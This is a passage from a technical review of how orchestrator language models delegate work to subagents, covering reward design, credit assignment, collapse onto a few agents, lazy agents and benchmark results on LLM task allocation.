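The finished swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% for a single Kimi K2.5 agent. On WideSearch, which tests collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%, and the swarm reached given target scores 3 to 4.5 times faster. On Moonshot's internal tests, designed for large parallel jobs, the swarm scored 58.3% and the single agent 41.6%.

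A single agent, however, achieved much of the improvement on BrowseComp by discarding its history whenever its context grew too long. It scored 74.9%, which closes about four-fifths of the gap with the swarm. The swarm could also take many more steps, since each subagent had its own allowance of 100. Moonshot AI's later account gives much lower BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, but omits the test conditions that might explain the difference. These results all compare a swarm with a single agent, so they don't isolate the effect of training the orchestrator. The rising accuracy during training is more direct evidence that the orchestrator learned to delegate.

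### Charging for each step

Kimi's orchestrator writes its subagents' roles, so it has no fixed list of members to leave unused. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator that chooses from an existing pool of agents. Each agent combines a language model with a way of reasoning, such as criticising or refining earlier work, and some also have tools. The orchestrator uses the task and the current state to give every agent a probability of acting next, then draws one. Choosing a terminating agent ends the run, so the system can learn when to stop without a separate mechanism.

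The system, called Puppeteer, is meant to drop some of its members. Dang and colleagues want training to result in "dynamically suppressing unhelpful or costly agents", and the reward subtracts a cost for each step. If T is the last step, the reward is

R_T = r − λC_T at the last step

R_t = γR_{t+1} − λC_t at each earlier step

C_t = F × log(1 + t/φ)

Here r is the quality of the final answer, between 0 and 1. F reflects how much computation the step uses, φ is the maximum number of steps, and λ sets the weight of computation against quality. The discount γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Dang and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and γ to 0.99.

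Suppose F is 1, the limit is four steps, and the logarithm is natural. A correct answer then earns a reward of 0.93 after two steps and 0.79 after four. If two agents get 70% of answers right, taking two more steps increases the expected reward only if it raises the success rate above 84%. Adding an agent that raises the rate from 70% to 75% makes the group more accurate but lowers its expected reward, so training discourages calling that agent. Whether that is a mistake depends on λ, the weight the designers give to computation. The penalty for each step also grows with t, so the same agent lowers the reward more as the fourth choice than as the second.

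After each batch of runs, the training method, REINFORCE, adjusts the probability of every choice in a run according to that run's total reward. Dang and colleagues tested the orchestrator before and after this training. One pool of agents used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and came in two versions. In the first, all the agents used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and differed only in their reasoning and tools. In the second, they used several models. The scores below are out of 100.

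| Test | Same model, before | Same model, after | Several models, before | Several models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic | 24.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 45.0 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 63.0 |
| Software from written requirements | 69.8 | 72.5 | 66.5 | 62.7 |
| Sentences from unrelated concepts | 63.2 | 73.4 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| Average | 50.7 | 61.5 | 62.7 | 63.2 |

When all the agents used the same model, training improved every score. It raised Puppeteer's average from below to above that of the best competing method, which used the same Llama model and averaged 53.6. When the agents used several models, the average hardly changed and two of the four scores fell. The two declines might be due to chance, or to the reward, which penalizes each step and so can favor using fewer steps even if quality falls slightly.

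Dang and colleagues report that the method also required less computation. They attribute the improvements to more compact, cyclic patterns of work, in which the orchestrator returns to agents it has already used.

A learned rule can also reduce an agent's role without dropping it. RCR-Router learns to choose among four token budgets instead of only calling an agent or leaving it out. The earlier AgentPrune (2024) pruned messages between agents. An agent whose messages reach no one still uses tokens but can't influence the answer, so heavy pruning can exclude an agent that appears to be working.

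### One reward for many decisions

All these systems learn mainly from a score for the whole run, although a run contains many decisions. If every decision gets the same credit, the signal about each one weakens as the group grows, an effect Zhang calls credit diffusion.

Suppose n subagents each do good work half the time, independently of one another, and the reward is the proportion that did good work. One subagent's good work raises the reward by 1/n. Meanwhile, the varying work of the others moves the reward up and down, with a standard deviation of

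√(n − 1) / (2n)

With four subagents, the signal is 0.25 and this noise is 0.22. With 100, they are 0.01 and 0.05. The number of runs needed to detect one subagent's contribution grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, which is proportional to n − 1. A group of 100 needs 33 times as many runs as a group of four, and a group of 300 needs about 100 times as many.

Freezing the subagents solves only part of this problem. Moonshot AI argues that when the subagents are frozen, a run's success or failure clearly results from the orchestrator's decisions. But an orchestrator that starts 100 subagents has made at least 100 decisions, and the reward for the run doesn't show which were good.

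Wu and colleagues also train the subagents and give them separate credit. During training, another language model labels each subagent's report helpful, neutral or harmful. Its input includes the question, the correct answer, the subagent's task, the report and the evidence the subagent found, but not whether the group succeeded. A report can be helpful without containing the answer, for example by ruling out a plausible candidate.

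The labels determine how much credit or blame a subagent gets for the group's result. When an attempt is below average, the method marks down the orchestrator and the subagents with neutral or harmful reports, but not those with helpful reports. When an attempt is above average, a subagent with a harmful report gets no credit. The method also divides the subagents' credit by the number of subagents that receive any, so starting more of them doesn't by itself produce a larger update.

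Wu and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives on BrowseComp. All three started from the same model, which had already learned from examples how to delegate.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only, subagents frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
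| All agents, shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| All agents, credit for each report | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

With shared credit, helpful reports became rarer and harmful ones slightly more common, as expected if training rewards some bad reports and penalises some good ones. With credit for each report, accuracy was only one point higher than before reinforcement learning, but the number of critical steps fell by 39.5%, even though the reward didn't penalise steps or tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports made corrective searches unnecessary, though they didn't measure this directly. If they are right, a group can learn to use fewer steps without a penalty that pushes it to call fewer agents.

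The same judge supplied the labels for training and for the table, so the percentages of helpful and harmful reports partly reflect how well the model learned to meet that judge's criteria. The judge also needs the correct answer, which limits the method to questions with known answers.

Freezing the subagents did poorly in this comparison, but the experiment didn't reproduce Kimi's method. The reward had no parallelism or completion terms, and the model was much smaller than Kimi K2.5. Wu and colleagues also point out that freezing can cause problems after training if the developer uses the newly trained model for both roles, because the orchestrator will then direct subagents that differ from the ones it learned to work with.

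### Agents without a record

An orchestration trace contains only the consequences of the decisions the orchestrator made, so even judging every report perfectly wouldn't show what another agent would have done. Zhang therefore calls the value of a decision to start a subagent non-identifiable, meaning that the traces alone can't determine it.

Suppose the orchestrator always gives the trade journals to searcher B, and the group answers 60% of questions correctly. It might have answered 40% or 80% correctly with searcher D, but the traces would be the same either way because D never appears in them. Ten thousand more runs with B would make the 60% figure more precise without providing any information about D.

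Training does produce some comparisons, because the orchestrator draws its choices at random. If D has a 1% chance of being chosen, 1,000 runs will include it about ten times, with around four successes if it is the weaker agent and eight if it is the stronger. That is enough for a rough estimate. But the probabilities must add up to 1, so each update that makes B more likely takes probability away from the other agents. Once D's chance has fallen to 0.1%, another 1,000 runs will include it about once. A single failure could then lower D's chance further, although even an agent with an 80% success rate fails one time in five. The orchestrator could therefore end up choosing one agent almost every time without having tested the others properly.

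Comparing several attempts at the same question, as in Kimi's training, doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attempt that used D may also have started from a better plan or had more luck with its searches. A cleaner test would rerun the task from the moment of the decision, with D in place of B and everything before that point unchanged. It would need several repetitions, because language models vary from run to run, and each repetition would take about as much computation as the rest of the original run. Such comparisons are still rare for single messages. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only one explicitly estimates how much a message contributed by considering what would have happened otherwise.

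Wu and colleagues credit agents report by report, but this doesn't fill the gap either. Their judge assesses the evidence in a report, not its effect on the final answer. An agent that received no task has no report to assess, and giving it one to try it out takes work away from agents whose value is already known.

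## Whether trained orchestrators stop using weaker agents

An orchestrator learns little about an agent it seldom calls, so the agent can keep a low rating after the reason for it is gone. The drift hypothesis is that training pushes an orchestrator's calls to its lowest-rated agents toward zero, even when continuing to use them would get the group better results for the same money. Testing this requires measuring how concentrated the calls become on a few agents and how much worse the group does as a result.

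Whether the group loses anything depends on why the agent's rating is low. Suppose the orchestrator stops calling searcher D. If B finds everything that D would have found, D is redundant, and dropping it saves money. If D is worse than B on most questions but better on the few that depend on trade journals, D is a specialist, and the group will do worse on those few without it. If D is as good as B but failed its first tasks by bad luck, the orchestrator has misjudged it. The hypothesis concerns specialists and misjudged agents, since a good allocation rule should drop redundant ones.

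### How a small lead grows

Many orchestrators choose agents through a softmax, which turns a score zᵢ for each agent, called its logit, into a probability:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

If calling agent i earns an average reward of rᵢ, the group's average reward is R = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. A small increase in zᵢ raises pᵢ at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at a rate of pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the effect on R:

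∂R/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − R)

Training methods such as REINFORCE move each logit, on average, in proportion to this quantity, so an agent's logit rises if its reward is above the group's average and falls if it is below.

With two agents, let p be the probability that the orchestrator chooses the stronger one, Δ the stronger agent's lead in reward, and η the learning rate. Each update raises the stronger agent's logit by ηp(1 − p)Δ and lowers the weaker agent's by the same amount, so the gap between them keeps widening even if Δ is small. Suppose the agents succeed 70% and 60% of the time, start with equal probabilities of being chosen, and η is 1. The weaker agent's share then falls to 10% after about 66 updates and to 1% after about 540. With success rates of 70% and 69%, the decline takes ten times as many updates, but the weaker agent's share still approaches zero.

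The share shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never reaches zero, and training may stop long before it gets close. The calculation also assumes that the agents don't change. If they learn too, the agents that the orchestrator calls more often get more practice, which can widen their lead. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) describes a related problem in neural networks made of separate modules, where the router and the modules start untrained. In one design, every training algorithm tested led to some collapse onto a few modules, and only two avoided a complete collapse.

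An orchestrator can keep using a specialist if it can identify the tasks that the specialist does better. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026) makes this point about a forecasting model that chooses between small add-on networks. If one of two networks is better on every input, the probability of choosing it goes to 1, so both stay in use only if each is better on some inputs.

Suppose a generalist answers 70% of ordinary questions and 50% of trade-journal questions correctly, while a specialist answers 60% and 90%. If one question in twenty is about trade journals, the generalist averages 69% and the specialist 61.5%. An orchestrator that can tell the two kinds of question apart can send each to the better agent and reach 71%. If it can't tell them apart, it will drop the specialist and stay at 69%. Losing the specialist lowers accuracy by 2 points overall and by 40 points on trade-journal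 questions.

### How a better agent gets shut out

The softmax calculation uses each agent's true average reward, but a real orchestrator has only a sample of results. Suppose agents A and B succeed 60% and 70% of the time. A simple rule tries each of them once and from then on calls whichever has the higher average so far. The chance that A succeeds and B fails on the first try is

0.6 × 0.3 = 18%

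A's average is then 1 and B's is 0. Later failures lower A's average but can't bring it down to 0, because the first success still counts. The group therefore never calls B again and loses about 10 successes in every 100 tasks for as long as it runs. Other sequences can also exclude B, such as when both agents succeed at first and B fails on its second call, so 18% is a minimum.

A group that overrates A corrects the mistake by continuing to call it, because A's average then falls toward 60%. The errors that last are mostly underestimates, because a group that underrates B gets no new results from it.

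Some working systems use a similar rule. *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) chooses agents by a moving average of their past performance that gives recent results more weight. It calls several agents for each question, so one bad result need not exclude an agent. But it chooses deterministically to make results reproducible, so it lacks the random draws that would occasionally bring a low-rated agent back. Zhou and Chan report higher accuracy than the best cheap model achieves alone. The system can update its averages only when the correct answers are known, so Zhou and Chan intend this kind of routing mainly for benchmarks and for settings where feedback arrives later.

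### Router-R1's preference for one model

The softmax calculation predicts that the orchestrator will send nearly all its work to a single subagent that is only slightly better than average, which Zhang calls "one-dominant-agent collapse." The survey lists this among the recurring failures of trained orchestrators, but it found no general fix and cites no study that measured the collapse.

The clearest measurement is of Router-R1, a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a question in several rounds, calling other models along the way. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) counts these calls across nine benchmarks and compares them with the calls made by a new router that uses a "skill handbook". The developers wrote the handbook by varying which agent handled a step and recording each agent's successes and failures by skill. For each step, the new router uses this record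 to estimate every agent's chance of success, subtracts a penalty for cost, and picks the agent with the highest score.

| Model | Share of Router-R1's calls | Share of the handbook router's calls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.02% | 15.38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.35% | 25.99% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.04% | 44.53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.00% | 11.50% |

On seven sets of questions, Router-R1 averaged 41.6% correct at a cost of 51.8 cents, and the handbook router averaged 47.4% at 38.4 cents. Router-R1 sent one in 2,500 of its calls to Mixtral, while the handbook router called Mixtral more than any other model, so Router-R1 seems to have misjudged it.

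The comparison doesn't show how much the collapse itself hurt performance, because the handbook also contains advice on how to proceed with a question, which may have improved the answers whichever models the router called. The figures come from the developers of the competing router. Router-R1 still did better than sending every question to the largest model, which averaged 33.8%.

*Router-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the system, reports rapid and robust convergence within 100 training steps, with reward rising as the policy's entropy fell. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible actions. But an orchestrator that excluded useful agents too early could produce the same pattern, as long as the agents it kept did reasonably well.

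Training can also narrow how an orchestrator works. xRouter's developers hoped that reinforcement learning would teach their orchestrator to switch models midway or run several in parallel. *xRouter* (2025) reports that the orchestrator instead kept settling on a simple routine of analysing the question, picking a model and formatting the response. The developers suspect that current training methods explore too little to find complicated strategies when a simple one works fairly well.

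*Maestro* (2026) trained an orchestrator to choose combinations of models and skills, which raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%. When the orchestrator had 16 attempts at each question, it answered 84.9% of questions correctly at least once. The gap between 70.1% and 84.9% gives a rough idea of how much of the ability of these models and skills a trained orchestrator can leave unused on a single attempt, although some of the extra successes were probably luck and not better choices.

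### Shares that fall and recover

In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) used an analysis method called INFORM to follow an orchestrator through its training. The orchestrator chose among ten experts, which were three language models of about 8 billion parameters each, run with different amounts of randomness. The experts' weights stayed frozen. For each question, every expert wrote its first 30 tokens, and the orchestrator used these to decide which expert should start and which should follow. The tests covered school mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

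On all three, the orchestrator's hand-offs concentrated on fewer experts as training went on. This was partly by design, because training included a penalty and a schedule that reduced the number of experts in use.

The choice of starting expert changed less regularly. The table gives each expert's average probability of starting a programming task, measured after each pass through the training data. It lists only three of the ten experts, but the Gini coefficients are calculated from the probabilities of all ten.

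| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 3 | 15.8% | 8.5% | 15.7% | 7.1% | 35.4% |
| Expert 4 | 20.4% | 20.1% | 8.6% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Expert 8 | 6.8% | 0.7% | 19.2% | 18.6% | 30.3% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The orchestrator favoured Expert 4 at first and then almost stopped using it, as the drift hypothesis predicts for an agent with a low rating. Expert 8 fits the hypothesis less well, because its share fell below 1% and then rose to 30%. It may have recovered because this orchestrator, unlike one that sees only the reports of agents it has called, reads 30 tokens from every expert on every question.

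Ghosh and colleagues also measured each expert's influence on the orchestrator by calculating how strongly a small change in the numerical representation of the expert's text would alter the orchestrator's choice. Some experts had little influence even though the orchestrator called them often, and others had a lot of influence but were rarely called. Influence matched call frequency most closely in mathematics and least in general knowledge. Removing the least-called experts could therefore remove some that the orchestrator relies on.

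However, an expert can influence the orchestrator without influencing the answer. When Ghosh and colleagues masked the most influential expert on the general-knowledge test, the pattern of hand-offs changed 5.5 times as much as the choice of starting expert. The orchestrator's decisions therefore depended on that expert, but they may not have been any better for it.

Three versions of the orchestrator differed in both concentration and accuracy. One relied only on learned links between experts. On the mathematics and general knowledge tests, its calls were highly concentrated among the experts, with Gini coefficients of at least 0.80. It did well in mathematics but poorly in general knowledge and programming. A second version, which scored the experts on each question, spread its calls more evenly and did much better in general knowledge. The full orchestrator combined the two signals, had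 coefficients between about 0.35 and 0.60, and was the most accurate on every test. Strong concentration may not have caused the lower accuracy, because the most concentrated version also had less information about the question.

In a second pool, the experts ranged from 1 to 7 billion parameters and differed more in ability. Concentration was weaker and less stable there, particularly in general knowledge, although most hand-offs still went to a few models. If weakness alone led to exclusion, the wider differences in ability should have made concentration stronger.

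### Agents that add nothing

In some studies, the orchestrator was right to drop agents. Ghosh and colleagues compared their trained orchestrator with MetaGPT, a framework that imitates a software company and called all five of its roles on every programming task. The trained orchestrator averaged 1.44 calls per task, using the project manager on 7% of tasks and the product manager on 10%. It solved 87.1% of the tasks, while MetaGPT solved 85.9%. The managers were therefore redundant on short programming tasks, though a large software project might need them.

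Automatically designed teams often contain redundant members from the start. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that design or direct teams automatically with a single model that answers each question five times, reasoning step by step, and returns the most common answer. The single model was usually at least as accurate as the teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost.

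DyLAN, one of the six systems, gives its agents different expert roles. With GPT-5, the agents agreed immediately and unanimously in more than 90% of cases, and replacing the experts with identical general assistants changed accuracy from 53.4% to 54.4%. In another system, MAS-Zero, a verifier picks the final answer from several candidates. It was strongly biased towards candidates that came early in its context, and chose those from the later search rounds less than 15% of the time. The agents in those rounds cost as much to run as the others but rarely affected the result. They may have been redundant, but the verifier's bias may also have caused it to overlook good answers from them.

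Better design can make roles useful. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote financial questions that naturally divide into parts and built a team by hand to answer them. One agent worked out the structure of the problem, others looked up prices or did calculations, and an ordinary program combined their results. A single GPT-5 model answered 57.0% of the questions correctly, while the hand-built team, also using GPT-5, answered 96.5% correctly at a similar cost. The roles in the automatic systems may therefore have been redundant because of how those systems divided the work.

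Models can be redundant in the same way. According to *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), two or three well-chosen models come close to the best accuracy that routers can reach by sending harder questions to stronger models. A router with such a pool gains little from additional models.

*LLMRank* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. With hindsight, the best choice among 11 models was one with fewer than 20 billion parameters for 52.8% of the questions in a large collection. These small models would be specialists if the larger ones failed on the same questions, but the larger ones could probably answer many of them too, in which case the small models' advantage was their price. A real router also has to choose a model before it is known which answers are correct. Neither paper measures how often an agent that training has excluded would have been the only one to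 succeed, which is the evidence needed to apply the drift hypothesis to a specialist.

### Lazy agents

An agent can stop contributing to the group even if it is still called as often as before. Researchers who trained teams of simpler programs called this the lazy-agent problem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's exploration can disrupt the first and lower the shared reward. Training then discourages the second agent from trying anything, and it becomes inactive.

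*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in language models. The researchers studied ReMA, in which a planner and an executor take turns on mathematics problems. Both use the same model with different instructions, and training rewards them for a correct final answer. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers hid one of its steps from the model and recorded how much the probabilities of the next step changed.

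The executor's influence rose slightly at first and then fell toward zero, while the planner's grew. The executor often returned a blank message or repeated what the planner had written. It still took all its turns, so a count of calls would have made the work look equally divided.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| System | 7 billion | 14 billion |
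|---|---|---|
| Team before training | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Team after ordinary training | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Single agent after training | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Team after corrected training | 58.43 | 62.49 |

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training method, which divides the update for each turn by the number of turns in the attempt. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another in four, each turn counts for a half in the short attempt and a quarter in the long one. Training therefore favours behaviour that ends the exchange sooner, and attempts with lazy behaviour did have fewer turns early in training.

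The researchers say that the bias also favours short attempts that fail, but the formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty for each turn larger. The division is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and removing it didn't fully solve the problem.

The corrected training also gives agents credit for steps that influence what follows, and teaches the executor to discard its earlier work and start again when it has gone wrong. On four of the tests with the smaller model, the single agent averaged 46.2 and the team averaged 41.0 after ordinary training. The corrected team averaged 47.2 without restarts and 50.0 with them. Making the executor contribute therefore brought the team about level with the single agent, and the restarts accounted for most of its lead. The lazy team did much worse than either, so ordinary training had suppressed useful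 contributions from the executor.

### Collapse toward cheap or expensive agents

The agents that lose out aren't always the weak ones. Jwalapuram and colleagues recorded which components two trained controllers chose. The components were different ways of using a language model, such as asking it once, having it reflect on its answer, or letting several copies debate.

On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching through a large collection of documents, 74.2% of the choices made by the first controller, MaAS, were a plain call that passes the question to the model and returns the answer. On difficult science questions, it spread its choices across the components, with shares between 11% and 24%. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute both results to the strength of GPT-5, the underlying model. With GPT-5, the components were about equally accurate, so accuracy had little effect on the controller's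 choices. Differences in cost determined its choices on BrowseComp-Plus, but those differences were negligible on the science questions, and the controller stayed close to the even distribution it had started with. This fits the softmax calculation, in which the probabilities change only if the rewards differ.

The second controller, MAS-Orchestra, chose the expensive components on every test. The table shows its choices in percent.

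| Test | Debate | Reflection | One chain of reasoning | Majority of several chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 84.9 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Advanced mathematics | 79.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Software repair | 43.7 | 56.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Document search | 61.3 | 38.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Finance | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MAS-Orchestra never chose the majority-vote agent, although majority voting usually matched or beat the automatic systems at lower cost. This suggests that MAS-Orchestra misjudged the agent, at least on the tests where voting did better. On the financial questions with GPT-5, however, MAS-Orchestra scored 6 points higher than majority voting at 1.9 times the cost, so excluding the agent may have been worth the money there.

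Routers trained on labelled examples can end up sending almost every question to the weakest model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the correct label for 79.3% of the test questions in one dataset. All three trained routers also scored 79.3%, by choosing that model almost every time. Removing some of the information they received about the questions made no difference, which suggests that they weren't using it.

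On medical examination questions, the collapsed router got 39.2% right, while a perfect choice of model for each question would have got about 83.3%. That gap overstates what a better router could gain, because the perfect choice also benefits from every lucky guess on a multiple-choice test. Still, the routers had stopped using the stronger models on questions where they were needed, because the smallest model was good enough for most of the training examples.

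*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes routers that move in the opposite direction as the budget grows, increasingly choosing the most expensive model even when a cheaper one would do. These routers predict a score for each model and choose the model with the highest score. If two models would really score 80 and 81, a two-point error in either prediction can reverse their order. With a larger budget, routers can afford more of the expensive models, and such errors increasingly favour the strongest. A cheap model can then lose nearly all its calls even though its predicted score is almost as high as the chosen model's.

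## What language models do when told to hand out work

An orchestrator can favour some agents over others without special training. Anthropic's research system relied on a rule in the lead agent's prompt, and a model in that position falls back on tendencies from its general training. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured these tendencies by having 20 language models assign tasks to a group of 12 smaller ones. It recorded how much the group achieved for its cost and how evenly each model spread the work.

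### The allocator as mayor

In the prompt, the allocating model plays the mayor of a small town, who must assign each task in a large project to one member of a team. The chosen member earns a commission whether or not it succeeds, and the others earn nothing. The mayor must allocate work "fairly and efficiently", but the prompt doesn't specify how much weight to give each goal. The members have anonymous names such as AAA, and a table lists their scores on five standard tests of ability. The mayor is also told to expect information about their costs, but the table contains none.

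Each of the 63 task sequences has 50 questions, either mathematics problems or questions that require facts from several sources. The mayor reads a question, writes out its reasoning and names a member to answer it. If the member answers wrongly, the mayor can give the question to someone else, up to a fixed number of retries, before moving on. A sequence takes about 100 assignments.

After each assignment, the mayor receives the result and an updated table of every member's task count, successes, cost and return. It also receives the return and the Gini coefficient for the whole group. Only the last three turns of the conversation stay in its context. The running totals preserve much of the earlier information, but not details such as which kinds of question a member got wrong.

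The final score multiplies evenness by efficiency:

score = (1 − Gini) × return

Here the Gini coefficient measures how unequally tasks were divided among the 12 members. If k members share all the work equally and the others get none, 1 − Gini is k/12, so 1 − Gini is 0.5 when six members share equally. The return is the number of correct answers divided by the total cost. An answer's cost is its length in tokens divided by the speed at which the member's model produces tokens, so large, slow models cost more.

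Shi and colleagues grouped the questions so that the same members tend to do well throughout a sequence. Equality and efficiency therefore conflict, because giving tasks to weaker members tends to lower the return. The grouping also leaves little room for specialists, who could improve both equality and results.

### Less equal than chance

The table shows five of the 20 models and four simple rules that Shi and colleagues ran for comparison.

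| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi K2 (3rd) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (4th) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Grok 4 (16th) | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: random member | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: member with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
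| Rule: one of the few members with the highest return | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| Rule: one of the six members with the highest return | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

The scores don't exactly equal the products of the other two columns, probably because they are averages over the sequences.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are strongly utilitarian, by which they mean putting the group's productivity ahead of equality. The models did neglect equality, since even Kimi K2, which spread the work most evenly of the 20, scored well below random assignment. Random assignment scores about 0.82 with 100 random draws among 12 members, and it falls short of 1, a perfectly even split, only by chance.

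An allocator that gives up equality should get higher productivity in return. The highest return any model achieved was 69, while the rule that chose among the few most efficient members reached 122. That rule used each member's return so far, which the models could also read in the feedback. Grok 4 gave up a good deal of equality compared with random assignment and got almost no extra return. Random assignment outscored 15 of the 20 models, and the rule that favoured the member with the fewest tasks outscored all of them.

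The return may make some models look worse than they were, because it falls when an allocator uses more computing time per correct answer. In an invented example, a small member solves 60% of questions using 1 unit of computing time on each, and a large member solves 70% using 10 units on each. Giving every question to the small member yields a return of 0.6. Splitting the questions equally raises the success rate to 65% but cuts the return to 0.12. The benchmark's score does not include how many questions the group solved, so some models may have used more computing time to gain accuracy that the score does not show. A few members that use a lot of computing time could also explain why choosing among the top six did so much worse than choosing among fewer.

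The label "utilitarian" is also doubtful because the benchmark treats tasks as welfare, and every assignment pays one commission, whoever receives it. A wrong answer even adds a commission, because the mayor can then pay another member to try. A utilitarian who counted commissions would therefore have no reason to prefer strong members. If each further commission is worth less to a member that already has many, a utilitarian would spread them equally.

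The 12 small models also have no real stake in the commissions, so the results are better evidence of how models interpret a request to be fair and efficient than of whose welfare they value.

### Trusting the profile

Some of the lost efficiency may come from relying on the table of test scores. Shi and colleagues calculated how closely the number of tasks each member received correlated with its initial profile and with its actual return. For Grok 4, the correlations were 0.88 with the profile and 0.26 with the return. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, they were 0.56 and 0.76. Eight of the ten lowest-scoring models followed the profiles more closely than the returns, but only one of the ten highest-scoring models, Kimi K2, did so.

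Shi and colleagues call this profile bias. Because the table omitted costs, a mayor that relied on it could keep choosing accurate but expensive members. A cheap member with poor test scores would then get little work, even though its results were in the feedback. A trained orchestrator can keep a low rating because it has no new evidence, but here the evidence was available and some models gave it little weight. Profile bias doesn't explain every low score. GPT-5-High came last even though, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.74, it followed the returns almost as closely as DeepSeek-V3-0324 did.

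All 20 models came out between March and September 2025, and newer ones have since superseded them. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models available in April 2026, each of which could hand part of a task to any of the others. For each hand-off, the researchers identified the skill involved and checked whether the model delegating the work had chosen the peer with the highest pass rate for that skill on earlier tasks.

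| Information about the peers | Hand-offs | Best peer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Profiles from public sources, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |
| Summaries by two other models, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured pass rates, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% |
| Measured pass rates, available on request | 122 | 29.5% |

With ten peers, a random pick would be right about 10% of the time. Orchestrators given profiles compiled from developers' claims and public leaderboards therefore did no better than chance, and worse than when they knew only the peers' names. Even the best result is low, given that the measured records contained the pass rates that defined the best peer. The orchestrators also handed off less often when they had to request the records, so part of the improvement may come from which tasks they still handed off. Some of the pass rates were based on about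 a dozen tasks, so the peer with the highest rate was not always the most capable.

Names alone can also influence the choice. GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, although that figure comes from only 52 hand-offs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose its developer's other model about 1.5 times as often as expected. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than expected, and Anthropic's models showed no preference for or against other Anthropic models.

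Choosing better peers made no measurable difference to the results. The orchestrators handed off work at most 0.41 times per task on average, and almost never on customer-service tasks, so the choice of peer could affect only a small part of the outcome. As an optimistic upper limit, Gao and colleagues estimate that giving every task to the best peer would raise scores by 15 to 31 percentage points.

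Records of past performance did help in *SwarmBench*, where the orchestrator had to delegate because it couldn't use tools or answer itself. The orchestrator started with descriptions of the subagents' models based on public information. The researchers then added three kinds of notes from earlier runs: general workflows, practical tips, and accounts of how each model had performed. With all three, GPT-5.4's scores rose on all four tasks tested. Removing the performance accounts lowered scores by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 for the tips and 1.2 for the workflows.

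### Shorter reasoning, promises and threats

Small changes to the mayor's instructions altered how evenly the models divided the work. Shi and colleagues report that evenness fell and efficiency rose when they asked nine of the models to explain each choice in one short sentence. They conclude that models become more utilitarian when they think less.

Their detailed figures support only the first half of this claim. Excluding DeepSeek-V3.1, whose published figures conflict, evenness fell for seven models and rose slightly for GPT-5-High, with an average drop of 0.08 across the eight. The return rose for four models and fell for four. Hunyuan-TurboS's evenness fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and its return from 69 to 47. The instruction did not shorten o3's output, but o3's evenness still fell by 0.04, so the smaller changes may have little to do with the length of the reasoning.

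The researchers also tried to make the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring models fairer by adding one of four passages to the prompt. One said that greater fairness would strengthen the mayor's position, and another said that an unfair mayor risked dismissal. The other two appealed to justice and to the team's shared values.

| Addition to the prompt | Change in 1 − Gini | Change in return | Change in score |
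|---|---|---|---|
| Promised reward | +0.08 | −7.28 | +1.38 |
| Threat of dismissal | +0.08 | −6.26 | +1.52 |
| Appeal to justice | +0.03 | −2.69 | +0.63 |
| Appeal to shared values | +0.02 | −1.03 | +0.48 |

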